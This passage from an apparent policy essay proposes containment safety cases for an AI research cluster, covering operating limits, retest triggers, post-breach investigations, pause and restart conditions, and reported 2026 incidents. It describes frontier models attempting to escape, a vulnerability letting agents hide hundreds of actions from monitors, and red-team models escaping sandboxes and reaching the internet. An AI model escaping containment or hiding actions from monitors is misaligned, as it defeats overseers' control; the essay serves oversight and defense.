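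The trigger for newly disclosed flaws only works if someone discloses them. During its autumn tests, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An AI developer that waited for security announcements would have had no announcement of this flaw to react to.

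Between retests, operating limits keep the cluster within the conditions that the safety case assumed. With invented figures, they could be:

- **Skill.** Runs stop if M's score, with its two safety factors, exceeds 40 hours, or if nobody has measured it for eight days.
- **Attempts.** The fifth serious attempt in a month starts a review, and the eleventh in six months stops all runs.
- **Recording.** M runs only while the perimeter recorder works. Each day an assessor's program sends a harmless forbidden message, and runs stop if the recorder misses it.
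- **Exceptions.** Any temporary opening in the firewall closes by itself after four hours, and M doesn't run while one is open.
- **Stopping.** A monthly drill has to stop M within ten minutes of a simulated escape.
- **Expiry.** The claim ends on 30 June 2027, even if no trigger has occurred.

The review at the fifth attempt works like a valve's administrative limit. If attempts came at random at a rate of ten in six months, a given month would have five or more only about 3% of the time. A fifth attempt in a month therefore suggests the rate has risen, while the developer can still act.

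Researchers change tools and tasks constantly, so this many triggers could leave a research cluster in permanent testing, as some developers will object. Most changes, however, require only a test of the affected part, as with a single valve, and the developer can approve a family of similar tools in advance. If changes are too frequent for even these tests to keep up, nobody knows how well the cluster contains M, and the developer shouldn't claim to know.

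### Investigations after a breach

After the July breach, OpenAI investigated its own systems with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, separately investigated the models' behaviour and published a report in August. METR has since begun to investigate Anthropic's incidents. According to Tom's Guide, it proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

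These are good ways to find out why a model tried to get out. Assessing a containment claim also requires finding out why the barriers failed, whether earlier tests should have caught the flaw, and which other clusters have it. In the July case, most of the public evidence on those questions comes from OpenAI and advisers it chose. A fully independent investigation would need to examine the system as it was when the failure was found. The developer can first stop M and cut the connections, but it should preserve a copy of the cluster and its logs before repairing anything.

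METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's internal systems more directly, in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the repairs, so there was no independent equivalent of a leak test's as-left result.

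### OpenAI's pauses and the conditions for restarting

OpenAI paused work several times. Immediately after the July breach, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which jobs could resume. In August it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. After the September breach it paused training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October.

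OpenAI may not have been free to choose whether to pause in July. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), outside experts argue that the models may have reached a risk category for which the company's own policy required a temporary halt to development. Outsiders could hardly settle this, because they would have had to judge the models' ability from an incident report. Under the triggers for cluster A, a recorded breach is enough to stop M, even if people haven't agreed on how capable M is.

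The conditions for restarting varied in how easily an outsider could check them. The largest run was to wait until OpenAI had assessed the behaviour of models in smaller runs, validated its safeguards and established "more evidence of alignment". No assessor could check that last requirement, because any additional evidence would satisfy it. Individual Astra jobs could restart once they moved to an environment that met the new security standard, which was easier to check. An assessor with that standard and a complete list of jobs could check each one, but the public has neither.

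The testing before the October restart came closest to a leak test. OpenAI had teams of its own models attack the research environment, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The models escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training. It deserves credit for publishing such a bad as-found result, which few companies would volunteer.

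OpenAI's summary of the exercise is harder to use as a pass mark. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. That could be true even if there were a route that took effort or one that the monitors could see, and either would be a breach for cluster A. OpenAI also published its account on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, which was too late for outsiders to influence the decision to resume.

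### When cluster A may restart

Finding the hole and closing it is not enough for a restart, because a breach also counts against the whole safety case. Suppose that before the breach there was a 5% chance that the argument was wrong, and that a wrong argument would certainly lead to a breach within six months. If the argument was right, the chance of a breach was 0.5%. The probability that the argument was wrong, given a breach, is then

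0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.91.

Bad luck could explain the breach, but a mistake in the case is about ten times as likely. Even if a wrong argument led to a breach only half the time, the probability of a mistake would still be 84%. The reviewers therefore have to find out which sub-claim was false and what else depended on the same mistake. For example, if a cable was missing from the list of connections, the rest of the list is in doubt too.

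The developer could commit itself to these conditions before the first run:

1. An assessor has the as-found records and agrees on the cause of the breach.
2. The developer has searched its other clusters, and any outside testing firm's systems, for the same cause.
3. The attack that succeeded now fails, and so do new campaigns by attackers who know about the repair.
4. If M got through the perimeter, the count of clean perimeter trials has started again from zero and reached 1,030.
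5. The reviewers have recorded their new level of doubt, and the claim still meets its target.
6. The assessor has published a statement that the cluster failed, and that it has since met the other five conditions.

After the restart, every test returns to its shortest interval until the cluster has passed twice in a row. Both passes have to use the current version of M, because otherwise they would show only that the repaired cluster can contain a model the developer no longer uses.

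The short statement required by the sixth condition needn't reveal anything useful to an attacker. It has to appear before M runs again, while an objection can still change the decision, but the full report can follow within 90 days.
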